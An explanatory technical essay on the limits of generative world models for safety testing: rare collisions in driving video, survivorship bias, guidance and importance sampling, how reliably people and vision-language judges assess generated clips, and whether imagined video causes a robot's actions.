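Suppose the driving software causes a collision once in 10,000 rollouts, and the generator reproduces this rate exactly. The chance of seeing at least one collision in n independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the collision rate. For 300 rollouts, that is about 3 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the reviewer needs about 30,000 rollouts, or 83 hours of ten-second clips. If the generator produces collisions at a tenth of the true rate, she needs ten times as many rollouts, and she can't tell from the clips that the rate is too low.

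Measuring the collision rate takes even more rollouts. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a simple count as 1/√(Np), where N is the number of samples and p is the probability of the event. With 30,000 rollouts, the reviewer can expect about three collisions, and the error is 58 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent takes a million rollouts, or nearly four months of continuous video.

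The rollouts must also start from scenes where the hazard can occur. Perhaps one street in a hundred has a child standing behind a parked van, and the child runs out in one in a hundred rollouts that start there. Averaged over all streets, the rate is again one in 10,000, but 30,000 rollouts from a street without a child will never show a child running out.

### How training and sampling change the frequencies

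*Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) points out that any finite dataset contains few rare events, which makes it hard for generators to learn how often those events happen. In a training set of 15,000 clips, an event with a frequency of one in 10,000 appears 1.5 times on average and has a 22 percent chance of not appearing at all.

The training loss averages over all clips, so an event in one clip out of 10,000 has little effect on it. The hazard may also be small within the picture. If the autoencoder compresses a frame to 64 by 40 cells, a pedestrian who covers 24 of them takes up less than 1 percent of the frame. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the loss would still be lowest when the model matched the true distribution, but in practice a network can reduce its loss more by improving road surfaces and buildings than by getting the pedestrian's movements right.

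Developers then change the frequencies again when they generate video. Many use *classifier-free guidance*, which makes a clip follow its conditions more closely. At each denoising step, the program computes the velocity with the conditions c and without them (∅), and exaggerates the difference:

v_guided = v(z, k, ∅) + γ [v(z, k, c) − v(z, k, ∅)].

A guidance strength γ of 1 gives ordinary sampling, but γ is usually higher. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) explains that guidance approximately samples from a sharpened distribution. In the notation used here, a future's probability becomes proportional to p(future) · p(c | future)^γ, so futures that fit the conditions c well become more common and others become rarer.

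For example, suppose a crash should appear in 1 percent of clips, and the conditions fit a crash half as well as they fit a safe ending. With a guidance scale of γ = 2.5, the crash appears in about 0.36 percent of clips. If the conditions instead fit the crash twice as well, its share rises to 2.8 percent. Guidance can therefore make a hazard rarer or more common, so counting collisions in guided clips doesn't measure the probabilities that the model learned.

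In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly how guidance affects samples in a simplified case where the possible outputs form several clusters. Guidance exaggerated the features of each cluster, but it also pulled samples towards the output that the generator produces when its starting noise is zero. This suppressed the outer tails of the distribution, although they proved that the pull has a limit. They found the same effects in large image generators but did not test video.

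The number of denoising steps also matters. In a two-dimensional test problem, Subedi and colleagues estimated the probability of an event that happens 1.4 times in 100,000. With ten steps, the estimates ranged from 35 percent too low to 257 percent too high, depending on the method and the spacing of the steps. With 1,000 steps, the error was below 1 percent. These figures don't apply directly to real-time video generators, which are trained further to work with few steps.

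Learning errors don't always make a network underestimate rare events, either. In the same test problem, a trained network overestimated the probability of an event that happens seven times in 1,000 by 4 percent, and that of the rarest event by 23 percent. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) addresses how estimates of rare risks can change from one saved version of a generative model to the next. With driving footage, however, there is a specific reason to expect too few accidents.

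### A test on 100 real accidents

Drivers in dangerous situations usually brake or steer away in time, so the recordings end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that a model trained on such recordings learns what follows a dangerous moment only from cases that ended well. The researchers call this *survivorship bias*.

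To measure this, the researchers took 100 dashcam recordings from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos, in which the car carrying the camera was in a collision. They started the predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. Each model received a single frame and the path the car actually drove, and generated the next 25 frames, including the movements of all other road users. The researchers labelled each generated video by hand as a collision or no collision, with the models' names hidden and the videos in random order.

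Starting half a second before the impact, two existing driving world models, Vista and GEM, generated collisions in 9 and 12 of the 100 scenes. The researchers' own *neutral world model*, which they trained on accidents as well as ordinary driving, generated collisions in 86. The margin of error on each figure is roughly 6 or 7 percentage points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers also looked at what happened instead of the crashes in clips from Vista and GEM. Most often, the generated car left the path the researchers had specified, for example by stopping early. In other clips, the gap to the other vehicle never closed, because both moved at a similar speed or the scene froze. These two patterns accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes for both models. In the remaining clips without a collision, the other road user changed course or speed, or vanished.

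In one recording, a van crosses the car's path and the two collide. Vista made the van disappear, while GEM stopped the car. In another recording, the car runs into the vehicle in front. Vista made that vehicle keep pace with the car, and GEM made it accelerate away. All of these outcomes except the vanishing van happen in real traffic, so a viewer might not notice anything wrong.

### What the neutral world model changes

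The neutral world model is based on Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. The researchers trained it further on ordinary city driving from the nuScenes dataset and on clips from MM-AU, and crash clips made up 41 percent of the training samples. They also gave more weight in the loss to other road users:

loss = E[ λ Σ W (ẑ − z)² ], with W = 1 + q Ā.

Here z is the correct latent, ẑ is the model's prediction, and λ depends on the amount of noise. Ā is larger in cells that contain road users, and q is 1 for frames in which the model receives boxes marking the road users' positions and 0 otherwise. Every cell keeps a weight of at least 1, so the model still learns to draw the background.

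How much of the improvement comes from the accident videos is unclear, because the neutral model also had a different loss and different guidance. Its guidance exaggerated the difference from the original Stable Video Diffusion, which could amplify what the model had learned from crashes. The guidance strength rose from 1 in the first frame to 9 in the last, while Vista used 2.5 and GEM 1.5. The neutral model had also trained on other videos from MM-AU, so its training data was similar in style to the test footage.

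A correct model might score below 100 percent, because the researchers chose only scenes that ended in a collision, and a single frame doesn't show how fast the other vehicle is moving. Some moments that look like these end in a near miss. If 60 percent of such moments end in a collision, a correct model would generate a collision in about 60 of the 100 scenes, and 86 would be too many. The researchers also generated only one video per scene, so the results don't show how likely a model is to generate a crash in any given scene. Still, 9 or 12 percent seems far too low half a second before an impact.

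The researchers also checked for false collisions. On 50 ordinary clips from MM-AU, the neutral model generated a collision in 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for each of the other models. On 100 clips from nuScenes, no model exceeded 1 percent. The MM-AU result suggests that the neutral model doesn't generate crashes merely because a video looks like dashcam footage. But 8 percent of 50 clips is only four, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percent. The ordinary MM-AU clips also came from the early part of each recording, before the situation became abnormal, so they don't test near misses, where a model trained on so many crashes might be most likely to generate a false collision.

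### Choosing actions from the generated futures

If a planner's predictions leave out a crash, they give it no basis for choosing the safer of two actions. To test this, the researchers selected 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a planned path from 0 to 1 for safety, progress and comfort. In each scene, two driving policies planned different paths, one scoring above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. A world model generated a video of each path, and a program scored the videos and picked the path whose video scored better.

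Paths chosen with Vista averaged 0.637 on NAVSIM, and those chosen with the neutral model averaged 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959, and choosing at random between about 0.48 and 0.58. These averages imply that the neutral model led to the better path roughly four times in five, and Vista about three times in five. The researchers picked scenes where the choice mattered, so the gain in everyday driving would be much smaller.

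The researchers also made recordings with a research van, which a human drove slowly while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across its path. From six trials, they selected 60 frames, half from before the dummy started to cross and half from while the van was braking for it. For each frame, the program had to choose between driving on and braking, and the driver's own choice counted as correct.

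| | Vista | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the crossing (30 frames) | 100% | 90% |
| Correct during the crossing (30 frames) | 30% | 100% |

The neutral model's three mistakes were all in the last frame before a crossing, where it led the program to brake slightly early. In one example from a crossing, driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98 based on the neutral model's videos. Based on Vista's videos, driving on scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59, because the van in them never got closer to the dummy.

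Ten frames from the same trial aren't independent, so the test is closer to one on six cases than on 60. The van reached only 2 to 4 metres per second. The program never controlled the van, because the neutral model takes 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame clip. The program also uses a single front camera, so it can't anticipate a hazard from the side until the hazard comes into view.

### How many generated collisions are real

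A model that shows most collisions correctly can still overstate how common they are. If the true collision rate in ordinary driving is one in 10,000, then 100 of a million rollouts should end in a collision. Suppose the model correctly shows 86 of them, but also shows a collision in 1 percent of the other 999,900 rollouts. That adds 9,999 false collisions, so fewer than 1 percent of the collisions it shows are real, and the apparent collision rate is about 100 times the true one.

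Half of the generated collisions would be real only if the rate of false collisions fell to about one in 12,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 35,000 ordinary clips without a single false collision, and the Wisconsin researchers had 150 ordinary clips.

Collisions on screen are much more likely to be real if a tester starts from dangerous moments. If one scene in ten really ends in a collision, 1,000 scenes contain 100 collisions. The model shows 86 of these and adds nine false ones, so about 90 percent of the collisions on screen are real. This assumes that the 1 percent rate of false collisions also holds in dangerous scenes, which may well be optimistic.

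### Training on more accidents

Adding accidents to the training data makes a model better at generating them but distorts how often they appear. Suppose a model reproduces its training mix perfectly and shows a collision in half its clips of an ambiguous scene. If crashes made up 41 percent of the training samples but happen in only one real case in 10,000, the training data inflated the odds of a crash by a factor of about 7,000. Dividing the scene's even odds by that factor gives a corrected crash probability of about one in 7,000. This correction assumes that the crash clips and the ordinary clips are each typical of their kind, but accident collections may favour the most dramatic crashes.

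Good accident data are also scarce. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of road accidents and kept about 144 scenarios after excluding those with poor tracking, unavoidable collisions or too little footage from before the crash. Accident videos also usually lack a record of the car's movements. The Wisconsin researchers had to estimate the movements from the images, so the actions their model learned from were uncertain.

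Developers can make artificial accidents instead. *AD-R1* (2026) did this for a model that predicts which parts of the 3D space around a car will be occupied, rather than what a camera will see. Such models have the same bias, and earlier ones tended to make other road users vanish rather than predict a collision. When the researchers drew 20 percent of the training samples from artificial failures, a score for predicting obstacles in the danger zone rose from 14.2 to 45.9. At 50 percent, that score was only slightly higher, at 46.1, and accuracy for the whole scene fell from 40.2 to 38.5. The score of a driving policy trained with the model also fell, from 89.8 to 87.4. The researchers attribute the drop in scene accuracy to the simplified physics of the artificial accidents.

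### Producing a hazard on purpose

Testers can create a particular hazard to see how the software copes with it, rather than wait for one to appear. In one method, *adversarial generation*, a program searches for movements by another road user that cause a collision, and a video model can then draw the result. The Wisconsin researchers used a program called STRIVE to plan dangerous paths in 158 nuScenes scenes. Their model followed the planned sideways movements closely, particularly for vehicles.

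Such a search can produce crashes that would hardly ever happen. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared crashes made by STRIVE and a second program, LD-scene, with reconstructions of real ones. Real drivers mostly braked in the last seconds before impact, whereas the generated drivers tended to keep accelerating. The mix of crash types also differed from that on real roads.

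A search for rare hazards can produce useless tests. A car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 12 metres to stop, even with hard braking and no reaction delay. If the search puts a pedestrian eight metres in front of it, no policy can stop in time, so the crash can't be used to judge how well the tested policy brakes.

Peng and colleagues' system, CrashSim, uses records of real crashes to guide the search. For each ordinary traffic scene, a vision-language model picks a likely type of conflict using American crash statistics. The system then finds a similar real crash and steers the simulated traffic to follow that crash's timing, including the moment when a driver notices the danger and reacts. The resulting crashes were closer to real ones in braking and crash type. The researchers used CrashSim to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near misses. In their tests, five driving planners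 differed more on this set than on ordinary scenes. CrashSim generates movements rather than video, so someone testing software that takes camera images would still need a video model to draw the scenes.

Stoler and colleagues also used real crashes to choose more believable adversaries. Policies trained against these adversaries had success rates 9.2 percent higher on average across seven tests. This result is evidence that realistic hazards make better training material, but a tester can't use it to estimate how often those hazards occur.

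A text prompt takes less work, as with Waymo's tornado and elephant, but somebody has to think of the hazard first. The generated video may also not match the prompt. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the prompt specified that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the generated robot lifted it.

A third option is to make all unlikely futures more common. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) flattens the model's distribution, in effect raising each probability to a power below 1. With only two possible futures and a power of 0.5, odds of one in 10,000 become about one in 100. The hazard's frequency on screen then no longer matches the model's original probability for it.

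All three methods show how the agent responds to a hazard without showing how often it will meet one. A tester can get the frequency from elsewhere. For collisions that follow from one kind of hazard,

P(collision) = P(hazard) × P(collision | hazard).

If a company's driving records show that another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 1,000, and the policy crashes in 2 percent of generated cut-ins, the estimate is one such collision in 50,000 trips. This works only if the generated cut-ins have the same range of speeds and distances as the real ones. If the generator makes them all too aggressive, the 2 percent will be too high. The rate of one in 1,000 might also be too low if the records come from a fleet of cautious test cars, which may encounter fewer cut-ins.

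### Weighting the samples

*Importance sampling* is a way to produce hazards on purpose and still estimate how often the model would generate them by itself. The program steers the generator towards the hazard, then gives each clip a weight that corrects for the steering:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ_i w_i · 1[x_i ∈ E], with w_i = p(x_i) / q(x_i).

Here p is the generator's ordinary distribution, q is the steered one, and E is the set of clips that contain the hazard. The term 1[x_i ∈ E] is 1 if clip x_i is in E and 0 otherwise. Suppose 500 of 1,000 steered clips contain a collision, and steering made each of those 500 clips 5,000 times as likely. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a collision, so they add up to 0.1 collisions in 1,000 clips, which gives an estimated probability of one in 10,000.

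A program usually can't calculate p(x) for a finished video. But if the generator adds fresh random noise at each denoising step, the probability of moving from one step to the next follows a known bell curve, and steering only shifts the centre of that curve. The program can therefore compute a ratio at each step and multiply them all:

w = ∏_s P(x_{s+1} | x_s) / Q(x_{s+1} | x_s),

where s counts the denoising steps, and P and Q are the probabilities without and with steering. The flow-matching method described earlier adds no noise after the start, so it would need a random version for this calculation.

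Subedi and colleagues improved on the basic method by generating many samples together, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low weights during denoising. They proved that the estimate is correct on average however badly the steering works, although bad steering makes it less precise. They used a diffusion model of the climate to estimate the probability of extreme heat combined with drought in the Pacific Northwest. For events with probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, the method was between 9 and 1,413 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

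Applying this to driving video would be harder. For extreme heat, a program can calculate from the predicted temperatures how far a sample is from the threshold and which way to push it. For a collision, the program would need a detector that works on half-finished video, and the steering might produce clips that the detector wrongly labels as collisions. A rollout also consists of many groups of frames, with the policy acting between them. The weights multiply from group to group, so a few clips with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

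Even a perfect calculation would give only the model's own probability of a hazard. If Vista generates crashes at a tenth of their true rate, importance sampling will estimate Vista's rate much faster, but the estimate will still be a tenth of the true rate.

### When the likeliest future should not decide

Training and sampling both favour likely futures, but a safe decision may depend on an unlikely one. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, call this the *likelihood-risk mismatch*. Their example is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic with its view partly blocked. The way is probably clear, but a pedestrian might step out from behind the obstruction, and that possibility determines whether the car may accelerate.

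Even a very small chance of a collision can justify waiting. Suppose waiting delays the car by five seconds, and society would accept a million seconds of delay to prevent one such collision. The car should then wait whenever the chance of hitting someone is above one in 200,000. A reviewer who watches the most likely future, or even the hundred most likely, will see an empty road whether the true risk is well above or well below that threshold.

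Ma and colleagues go further and object to reducing each future to its probability times its severity. Two futures can have the same product but call for different actions, for example if only one leaves room to brake. They propose that a model with a limited number of rollouts should include the most likely future and any credible ones that could change the decision. A planner could test whether a future meets that last condition by removing it and checking whether the ranking of actions changes.

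Deciding which generated futures are credible is difficult. A generator can draw a pedestrian behind every parked van, but a car that treated each one as a real hazard could barely move. Ma and colleagues argue that being able to generate a future does not make it credible, so they want each dangerous future to be supported by the current view, a calibrated probability or past experience. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, and it lists how to evaluate whether a future is relevant to a decision as an open problem.

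Calibration and importance sampling can't help with a hazard that the model is unable to represent. Calibration rescales the probabilities of the futures a model can generate, so a future with probability zero stays at zero. Importance sampling fails for the same reason, because it can only steer the model toward futures it can already generate. Suppose half of all real collisions are from behind and half from the side, but a model can generate only those from behind. If a developer adjusted the model until its total collision rate matched the real one, it would generate twice as many rear-end collisions as it should and still none from the side. Tests in the model would then not reveal that a policy never checked for cross traffic.

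Ma and colleagues therefore want the system to check, as it runs, whether the assumptions behind its predictions still hold. If they don't, the car at the junction could creep forward to see more, or wait. This depends on the system detecting that its model is missing something, which is easier when the view is blocked than when a kind of hazard never appeared in the training data.

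## How well people and vision-language models judge generated footage

A generated clip that shows a hazard correctly is useful only if the viewer, whether a person or a model, notices the hazard. The viewer is therefore part of the test, and researchers can measure how often the viewer misjudges clips and how many clips the viewer can judge.

### Telling generated clips from real ones

*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether people could distinguish the shooting game DOOM from GameNGen, a model that simulates it. Ten people saw 130 short clips from the model side by side with the real game and chose which was real. They were right 58 percent of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60 percent for 3.2-second clips; guessing would give 50 percent. In another 150 comparisons, using three-second clips taken after five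 to ten minutes of play, they were right half the time. The researchers, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often tell which was real after a few seconds.

However, GameNGen's predictions often diverged from the game within a few steps, even with the same key presses, because small differences in movement speed added up.

Later studies have used footage of ordinary scenes. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. The viewers correctly told real from generated clips 60 percent of the time. They identified as generated 79 percent of the clips that one model had animated from a still image, but only 43 percent of those that Veo 3 had made from text. They mistook 36 percent of the real clips for generated ones. The study used only six clips per method, and designers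 had picked the best of several attempts, so typical output may be easier to spot.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which three reviewers judged each of 17,850 videos and could also answer "uncertain". They were right in 60.3 percent of judgments on generated videos and 71.9 percent on real ones.

### Noticing impossible events

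A safety reviewer already knows that her clips are generated. She needs to notice whether anything in them is physically impossible, which is a different task. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, tested it with 16 untrained viewers, who made more than 12,000 judgments. Half the clips were real. The other half came from five video generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and the researchers had selected them because they contained clear physical errors. Viewers marked each clip as physically realistic or not. The score is

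J = (share of real clips judged realistic) − (share of generated clips judged realistic).

With equal numbers of real and generated clips, the share of correct judgments is (1 + J)/2. For clips filmed from outside the scene, J ranged from 25 to 37 percent across generators, so viewers were right 62 to 69 percent of the time. For first-person kitchen clips, which are closer to what a robot's own camera records, they were right 74 to 81 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as reliable detection. That seems too strong for the outside views, where about a third of the judgments were wrong even though every generated clip contained a clear error.

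Ten vision-language models did worse on the same task. The best scores correspond to about 60 percent correct for outside views and 55 percent for first-person ones. Giving the models more frames hardly helped, and one model's score on outside views fell from 13.7 to 8.1 percent when it received ten frames a second instead of one. Extra reasoning time added at most two points. These were leading models in early 2026, so current ones may do better.

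People may miss an error because they are watching something else. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people watching five-second clips, some real and some from Veo 3.1. When asked to pick out the generated clips, people were right 66.4 percent of the time, and 70.8 percent of the time for scenes based on the Physics-IQ films. In one generated clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while a single stick on the apparatus turns into two. People watching in order to describe the clip looked mostly at the balloon, while people searching for signs of AI looked more at the apparatus. In another, a tennis ball changes from green to brown as an orange ball rolls past. People who thought this clip was real had spent more time looking elsewhere.

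These are single examples, but someone reviewing robot footage could easily make the same mistake. If she is watching whether the gripper puts the cup on the tray, she may not see a second cup vanish behind it. She could watch each clip twice, first for what the robot does and then for anything impossible.

None of these experiments shows whether watching a simulated robot helps people predict what the real one will do or makes them trust it too much. The Veo study's repeat trials with real props tested the simulator, not its viewers. To test viewers, researchers could show clips to one group and only a table of success rates to another, then ask both to predict the results of real trials and rate their confidence. If the group that saw the clips were more confident but no more accurate, the footage would have caused overtrust.

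### Using a model as the judge

Watching RoboWorld's 4,186 rollouts once takes about 35 hours, so a majority vote of three people would take more than 100. Developers therefore use vision-language models for most of the judging. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to score robot behaviour, finds that the easier a verdict is to obtain, the less a high score reveals about the task.

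RoboWorld's judge, GPT-4o, receives one frame per second in two batches of 15, along with the instruction and the scoring rules. A rollout gets the higher of its two batch scores, and if the first batch shows a success, the program skips the second. An arm that puts a cup on the tray after ten seconds and knocks it off after twenty would therefore count as successful. This may be acceptable for ranking policies by skill, but a safety reviewer would want the second batch judged too.

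Small choices in the set-up can change the results. Jeon and colleagues let the judge use the wrist-camera view only to spot the generator's errors, because that view changes quickly and contains more errors. When the judge also used this view to assess success, the rank correlation with the real-robot leaderboard fell from 0.970 to 0.862.

*OSCAR* (2026), which introduces another robot world model, reports how often a judge is right about single clips. The judge, GPT-5, scored 100 clips of real robots that people had already labelled, half of them successes. It agreed with the human label on 78. It recognized 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes. If the true success rate is s, such a judge will on average report

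0.66 s + 0.10 (1 − s) = 0.10 + 0.56 s.

A policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time would appear to succeed 55 percent of the time, while one that succeeds 20 percent of the time would appear to succeed 21 percent of the time. A tester can reverse the formula to correct these rates, but the share of successes the judge recognized, 0.66, comes from only 50 successes and could be off by about 13 percentage points either way. The judge was also tested on real clips and might make different errors on generated ones.

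Ma and colleagues, who built the WMBench benchmark, compared a judge's scores with human scores on more than 5,000 generated videos. After further training on human ratings, the judge gave the same score as people 87.8 percent of the time and was off by two levels in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.757. This can happen when many videos share the same score, because a judge can then often match human scores without being good at telling the videos apart.

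Without human labels, researchers can at least compare judges with one another. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) does this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two judges each mark 90 percent of clips as successes, they will agree on 82 percent by chance, so an observed agreement of 91 percent gives a kappa of 0.5. The researchers chose two judges with moderate agreement and used their consensus. But two judges can also agree because they make the same mistake, such as missing a cup that floats beside the gripper.

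### Misread clips and wrong clips

A verdict can be wrong because the judge misread the clip or because the clip itself showed the wrong outcome. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), a report on a robot world model from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, measures misreading separately. Its judge is a small vision-language model that the researchers fine-tuned on videos of the same kinds of task. On 1,000 videos from the RoboTwin simulator, the judge was right 92.6 percent of the time. For 700 generated videos, three people labelled the outcome each video showed, even if it differed from what had happened in RoboTwin. The judge matched the majority label 91.4 percent of the time, close to its accuracy on the simulator videos.

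The researchers then tested the generator and judge together on five versions of a policy, running the same actions in RoboTwin and in the world model. After they adapted the world model with 1,000 rollouts of these tasks, its success rates differed from RoboTwin's by 2.4 percentage points on average. The judge alone had misread 8.6 percent of the generated clips, so some errors probably cancelled out. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose the 700 clips to cover the judge's whole range of scores, and its error rate on an ordinary mix of clips may differ.

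A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 60.

| Attempts | Real outcome | Clip shows | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Success | Success | Success |
| 10 | Success | Success | Failure |
| 10 | Failure | Success | Success |
| 30 | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The judge reports 60 successes, which is the correct total, but 20 of its 100 verdicts are wrong, and a quarter of the real failures appear as successes. A perfect judge would make the estimated success rate less accurate, because it would report the 70 successes that the clips show. Whether the errors cancel also depends on the policy. If the real success rate were 20 percent and both kinds of error happened at the same rates, the judge would report about 34 percent.

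A tester can find out whether the judge or the generator is at fault by keeping the judge and changing the generator. In *Pelican-Sim 1.0*, a planner chose among ten candidate actions by having a judge score a generated video of each. The planner succeeded 63.8 percent of the time with Pelican-Sim's videos and 52.3 percent with Ctrl-World's. The difference came from the videos, since the judge and the candidates were the same in both cases.

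*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) first tested its judge on the true videos and kept only the clips that the judge classified correctly. It then tested the judge on generated versions of 80 successes and 80 failures. Most remaining errors should come from the generator, although the judge may still misclassify a generated clip whose true version it classified correctly. The filter also removes the clips that are hardest to judge, so the results don't apply to those.

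### Which clips a person should watch

If a model judges most of the clips, someone has to decide which ones a person should also watch. Suppose there are 10,000 clips, 100 of them show unsafe behaviour, and a reviewer has time to watch 200. The model flags 258 clips as predicted failures, of which 60 are unsafe and 198 are harmless.

A random sample of 200 clips will contain two unsafe ones on average, with a 13 percent chance of containing none. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common unsafe clips are, but gives the reviewer few examples to learn from. If she instead watches 200 of the 258 flagged clips, she will see about 47 unsafe ones. But she will see none of the 40 that the judge missed, and may conclude that it catches every unsafe clip. She would also miss most of the invented successes.

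She could also run a second judge and watch the clips on which the two disagree. If the second judge also catches 60 unsafe clips, and 45 of them are the same ones, she will see 30 unsafe clips among the disagreements. This is a good way to find cases that confuse the judges, but she won't see the 25 unsafe clips that both missed or the 45 that both caught.

The practical answer is to mix these methods and record why each clip was chosen. The overall rate of unsafe clips is then

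(share flagged × unsafe rate among flagged) + (share not flagged × unsafe rate among the rest).

The second term is harder to estimate. If the reviewer watches 50 random unflagged clips and finds nothing unsafe, as many as 6 percent of all the unflagged clips, or nearly 600, could still be unsafe. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 40 unsafe clips that the judge missed, she would have to watch about 730 unflagged clips.

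The clips chosen to test a judge can make it look more reliable than it is. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which tests policies in a physics simulator, compares its automatic scores with human preferences on pairs of clips that the researchers chose because one policy was clearly better, so agreement on them is little evidence that the judge can handle close cases. In the same project, a judge gave one policy the highest score in a set of scenes even though the robot did little more than slowly lower its arm onto the workbench.

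Reviewers need to be tested too. In most of the experiments above, half the clips were generated or contained an error, but a person who expects one bad clip in 100 may watch less carefully. A laboratory can measure how many faults a reviewer misses by mixing in clips with known faults without telling her which they are. If she catches 30 of 40, she is probably missing about a quarter of similar faults in the other clips, though she may do worse on kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

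## Whether an agent's imagined video determines its action

Some robots generate video of what they are about to do, and a reviewer who can judge such footage well may also want to use it to explain the robot's actions. But the video can match an action without having caused it. Suppose the forecast shows a cup travelling around a laptop, and the arm then carries the cup around the laptop. The forecast and the action both start from the same camera image and instruction, so they could agree even if neither influenced the other.

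To find out whether the forecast belongs to the decision basis, a researcher has to change the forecast, keep everything else the same, and compare the actions. Let f be the part of the agent that outputs the action, o the current image, l the instruction, v̂ the predicted future, and ε any random noise used to generate the action. The test measures

D = ‖ f(o, l, v̂, ε) − f(o, l, v̂′, ε) ‖,

where v̂′ is the altered future. If D is zero whatever the alteration, the forecast plays no part in choosing the action. A value above zero needs a yardstick. If the gripper's target moves by 1 millimetre when the forecast changes but by 10 millimetres when only the noise changes, the forecast matters little.

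The result also depends on what the researcher alters. If the agent predicts in latent space, switching off the decoder removes the video but not the prediction, while altering the latents changes the prediction. The results of these two tests differ across five common designs.

### Acting on latents, with a decoder on the side

In the Dreamer agents, the picture has no influence on the action. In the version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the world model summarizes the situation at time t in a memory h_t and a code z_t for the current image. The agent and the decoder both work from these:

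action: a_t ~ π(a_t | h_t, z_t)
picture: x̂_t ~ p(x̂_t | h_t, z_t).

The picture x̂_t does not appear in the first line, so removing the decoder from a finished agent would not change its actions. The finished agent also doesn't predict the future before it acts, because it uses its 16-step imagined futures only in training.

The decoder matters during training. On a set of 14 tasks, the researchers blocked either the training signal that comes from reconstructing images or the one that comes from predicting rewards and values. The agent's performance depended mostly on the image signal.

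Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap built the latest version, Dreamer 4, around a transformer (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). They trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without access to the game. The transformer first learned to predict the latents of the next frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. They then added *agent tokens*, which carry the current task and take in information from the image tokens, and small networks that turn the agent tokens' outputs into actions and predicted rewards. Finally, the agent practised in futures that the transformer generated as latents. In the real game, the agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of hour-long episodes and diamonds in 0.7 percent. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds after learning only from recordings.

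None of the other tokens take in information from the agent tokens, so the task can affect the predicted frames only through the actions. The captions in the Genie 4 robotics experiment were not limited in this way.

The researchers decoded some of the practice futures into video people could watch. This footage can help explain the agent's habits. If lava did no harm in the generated game, for example, that could be why the agent walks into lava in the real one. People can also look for faults in the model by playing inside it. In one comparison, a human player could complete 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the best earlier model. But the decoded footage comes from practice, so it can't explain why the agent took a particular step in a particular game.

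### Scoring predicted outcomes

A planner compares its candidate actions by the scores of their predicted futures:

choose the a_i with the largest J(v̂_i), where v̂_i ~ p(v | o, a_i).

Altering a prediction changes the action only if it changes which candidate scores highest. If the top two candidates score 0.80 and 0.70, lowering the first score by 0.05 has no effect, but lowering it by 0.15 makes the agent choose the second.

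Whether imagined video affects an agent's action depends on what the scoring program J receives. WorldLine's judge takes generated video as input, as does the program that chose driving paths with the neutral world model, so changing the frames can change the choice in both. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes two planners that don't need images. PlaNet plans with latents and doesn't need to decode them, and MuZero searches through possible moves with a learned model that never reconstructs an image. Neither planner's choice depends on a decoded image, though changing the predicted latents could change it.

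A viewer who has the rejected clips and all the scores may still see much in the winning clip that had no effect on its score. If the clip shows a laptop, for example, she can test whether it mattered without using a robot, by painting it out of all the candidate videos and scoring them again. If the same path wins by the same margin, the laptop did not affect the scoring, although it may have influenced which paths the planner considered.

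A candidate can also get a good score for something the agent didn't cause. *CAG-WAM* (2026) points out that a predicted future can mix the effects of the candidate action with changes in the surroundings. If a person is about to put the cup on the tray, the cup may end up there in every clip, whatever the arm does. Including a candidate in which the arm stays still would reveal this.

### Generating the video first

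In an *imagine-then-execute* design, the agent generates a future and then works out which movements would produce it. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write this as

p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, l, v) dv,

where v is the future video and a is a short sequence of actions. The integral averages over all the futures that the model could generate, but in practice the agent usually draws just one. A policy that predicts actions directly computes p(a | o, l) without drawing any v.

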